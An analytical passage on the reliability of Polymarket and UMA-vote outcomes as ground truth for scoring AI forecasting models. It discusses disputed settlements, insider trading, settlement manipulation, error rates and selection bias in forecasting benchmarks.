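2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post an equal bond and challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
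3. After a challenge, someone makes a second proposal, which others can also challenge.
4. If they do, UMA holders debate the evidence online for a day or two, then vote over about 48 hours.

Each token carries one vote, and a ruling needs 65% of the votes. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, explains that voters on the losing side forfeit part of their staked tokens to the winners. This rewards agreement, like the annotators' bonus for siding with the majority, and works well when the truth is the obvious answer to agree on. But Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, warn that people may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders have visibly backed something else. They found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%.

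### A minerals deal and a suit

On March 25, 2025, a $7 million Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April settled as Yes, although the two governments had not reached a deal. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reported an allegation that one holder had used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected but refused refunds.

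It isn't clear that anyone did this for money. According to *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, no participant seems to have made a large profit. A quarter of the votes is far short of 65%, so many other voters must also have chosen Yes, perhaps to avoid the penalty for losing. Whatever the motive, a model that gave the deal a 3% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.94 instead of 0.0009.

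The second case was a dispute over the meaning of "suit". On May 22, 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or a matching set (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). In the last of three votes, No received 93.25% and Yes 5.44%, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market settled as No on July 8, after $242 million of trading.

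These voters stood to lose money by disagreeing with one another, so their large majority is weaker evidence than usual that the question was easy. No later evidence could settle it, since everyone had already seen the photographs. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose penalising wrong votes, but they exclude ambiguous markets because a question without a unique answer has no wrong votes.

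In August 2025, UMA began allowing only approved addresses to propose answers. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes an initial list of 37, which included employees of Polymarket and of the company behind UMA, and users with a good record. (Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose an answer.) Liu and colleagues found that more than half of challenges concerned answers proposed too early. The restriction should reduce such careless proposals, but it left the voting to the same token holders.

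Arguments over wording have continued. In one 2026 market, traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. It did, but disclosed the sale only after the deadline. On June 1, Polymarket added a note that late confirmation didn't count, and UMA's voters upheld No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. A model that correctly predicted the sale would have been marked wrong.

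### Voters with bets on the answer

Devor examined a random sample of 50 questions that UMA votes had settled. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the question, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. The bets may have influenced their votes, but someone who honestly believes the answer is Yes also has reason both to buy Yes and to vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that these votes had not changed the results.

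A Wall Street Journal investigation found that only about 20% of disputes had a voter with a financial stake, according to The Defiant (2026). Sampling error can't explain the difference between 20% and 72%, so the two newspapers probably counted different things.

An attacker could buy contracts on the losing answer for almost nothing, then buy enough UMA tokens to make that answer win the vote. Liu and colleagues found that the possible gain exceeded the cost of controlling the vote in 24 of about 3,000 challenged markets. UMA's defence is that a corrupt ruling would reduce the value of the attacker's own tokens. But that loss doesn't grow with the size of the market, and by May 2026 all UMA tokens were worth only about $46 million. Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who posts a bond send a suspicious ruling to an independent reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of those who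 voted wrongly.

The voting can also change what a late market price means. In March 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi Jinping about the war with Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor reports that on a $12 million market about whether they would talk that month, the price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents after a holder with about 10% of the vote announced support for it. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as No. By then, traders were forecasting the vote, so an evaluator who uses late prices should ignore those recorded after the first challenge.

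### Traders who know or influence the outcome

In April 2026, newly created anonymous accounts made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026). The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined all of Polymarket's settled markets and found that long-shot bets on military questions won 52% of the time, compared with 14% for long-shot bets overall. Inside knowledge is an obvious explanation, but a single military action can settle many bets at once, so the 52% figure may rest on few independent events.

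Insider trading makes the market an unfair baseline for models, even though it usually makes the price more accurate and doesn't make the outcome wrong. Suppose public evidence supports a 10% chance of an air strike, and insiders push the price to 60 cents before the strike happens. A model that forecasts 10% has a squared error of 0.81 and the market has 0.16, though no model without the insiders' information could be expected to do better. Comparing two models that have the same public evidence is still fair.

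Other traders influence the event itself. Stanford researchers blamed the design of Polymarket's bitcoin contracts for manipulation around settlement, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026). If a contract depends on the price of bitcoin at one moment, a trader can win by moving that price briefly. Polymarket's documentation now describes settlement on an average over time, which makes this harder. Raising bitcoin by $100 for three seconds moves a one-minute average by only $5. When manipulation succeeds, the recorded outcome is accurate, but predicting it required knowledge of the manipulator's plans. A contract that depends on a single news report gives traders a similar reason to put pressure on the reporter.

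### How often recorded outcomes are wrong

One argument for using resolved outcomes as the reference is that they are rarely disputed. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,334 disputes among 2.12 million proposed answers on Polymarket up to September 2026, or about 0.2%. Most Polymarket markets concern sports or cryptocurrency, where official scores and price feeds usually leave little to dispute.

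The share of disputed answers isn't an error rate, because a mistake is disputed only if somebody notices it within two hours and puts up $750. In July 2025, a $217,000 market on a baseball game settled in favour of the Dodgers, who had lost 18–1, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market*.

Political markets also seem more likely than sports markets to be disputed. Wen and colleagues classified 31.5% of disputed events as sports and 20.4% as politics, but Jia and colleagues counted more than seven times as many sports markets as political ones. Together, these figures suggest that political markets are about five times as likely to end in a dispute. This estimate is rough because the two counts cover different periods and group contracts differently.

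There is some evidence that most disputes end correctly. Wen and colleagues asked language models to research 259 disputed markets using only information from before the ruling. The best model agreed with the ruling in 232. Even if it was right about the other 27, only about 10% of these rulings would be wrong. But the model may have shared some of the voters' mistakes, or found their public arguments in its search, so the true share of wrong rulings could be higher.

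Bosse and colleagues checked settlements more directly. Their AI system wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025 and later settled them. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents answered each question, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent resolved disagreements. An expert forecaster then settled a random 100 by hand, taking 13 minutes on each. The system gave the wrong yes/no answer to two of these and failed to annul two others that had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

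The expert judged that three of the 100 questions should be annulled. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of them. One of the expert's three had no answer because a US government shutdown had stopped collection of the data it needed, so even questions based on official statistics can fail to resolve.

### How many wrong settlements would reverse a ranking

Random mistakes rarely change which model comes first. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability f has an expected Brier score of f(1 − f). If a share ε of settlements come out the wrong way round at random, the expected score becomes

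ε + (1 − 4ε) × f(1 − f).

The first term is the same for every forecaster, so random settlement errors at rate ε multiply the gap between two calibrated models by 1 − 4ε. On the questions of Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. If all those settlements were correct, randomly getting 2% of them wrong would reduce the gap from 0.015 to 0.0138. The ranking would reverse only if more than 25% were wrong.

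Far fewer are enough if the mistakes all favour the weaker model. When two forecasts differ by d, reversing the outcome changes the difference between their scores by 2d. The share of wrong settlements needed to close a gap is therefore the gap divided by 2d:

| Gap in Brier score | Forecasts differ by 20 points | Forecasts differ by 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 (Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5) | 3.8% | 1.5% |
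| 0.006 (GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini) | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.004 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6) | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The expert found wrong yes/no answers on 2% of questions, which would be enough in most of these cases, but only if nearly all the errors favoured the same model. That is of some concern here because Gemini 3 Pro both made the best forecasts and settled most of the questions, so it could have misapplied the same rule both times. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that Gemini ranked first in all 10,000 random resamples of the questions, but resampling can't reveal a shared error because every sample uses the same settlements. Having a different company's model settle the questions would be a better test.

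On Polymarket, the dispute rate is too low to matter much in a large, varied test. If 0.2% of questions were disputed, and every ruling was wrong and favoured the same model by the 50-point margin, the gap would move by only 0.002. Wrong settlements matter more in small tests. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions rests on 57 outcomes. One wrong settlement on a question where they differed from the market by 15 points would move their adjusted score by 0.0053, more than the 0.0047 that separates them from Cassi's system.

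### Which questions have outcomes

Even if every market settles correctly, the outcomes cover only the questions that someone chose to ask. Exchanges earn money from trading, so they have reason to favour popular subjects. Pew Research Center (2026) studied Polymarket accounts over six weeks that included the football World Cup. Among accounts that focused on one subject, the median sports trader made 69 trades, the median cryptocurrency trader 59 and the median politics trader 13. Jia and colleagues counted about 600,000 markets on sports and cryptocurrency, but 20,330 on science. A model's average score on a random sample of markets would be weak evidence of its ability to forecast scientific progress.

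Benchmarks then keep only the questions that have already settled, which can reveal the answer. Suppose 100 questions ask whether various events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 40% chance, spread evenly over time. About four will happen in the first year. An evaluator who collects the settled questions at that point will find only those four, all with the answer Yes. A model that assigns 90% to each will get a Brier score of 0.01, while one that correctly assigns 40% will get a worse score of 0.36.

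Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that some published tests included questions that could have settled only one way by the test date. One included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which by 2024 could have settled only as Yes. At least 3.8% of that dataset had settled early in this way, and in another dataset at least 10% of questions were trivial for a model that knew they had already settled. Writing questions from old news stories has a similar flaw, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. This removes the bias, but also most questions about the distant future.

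Bosse and colleagues avoided the problem by writing their questions in advance, with deadlines no more than about three months away. FutureSearch, where they work, noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. A model could score well on such questions by predicting that governments will be slow, even if it couldn't predict which plans will eventually go ahead.

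Their system also discarded nearly 90% of its candidate questions, keeping only those that AI reviewers gave the highest ratings for quality, clarity and ease of settlement. That makes the outcomes more reliable, but many events that people care about are excluded because their meaning is contested. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). A strict filter might well have rejected that question, though few forecasts that month would have been more useful.
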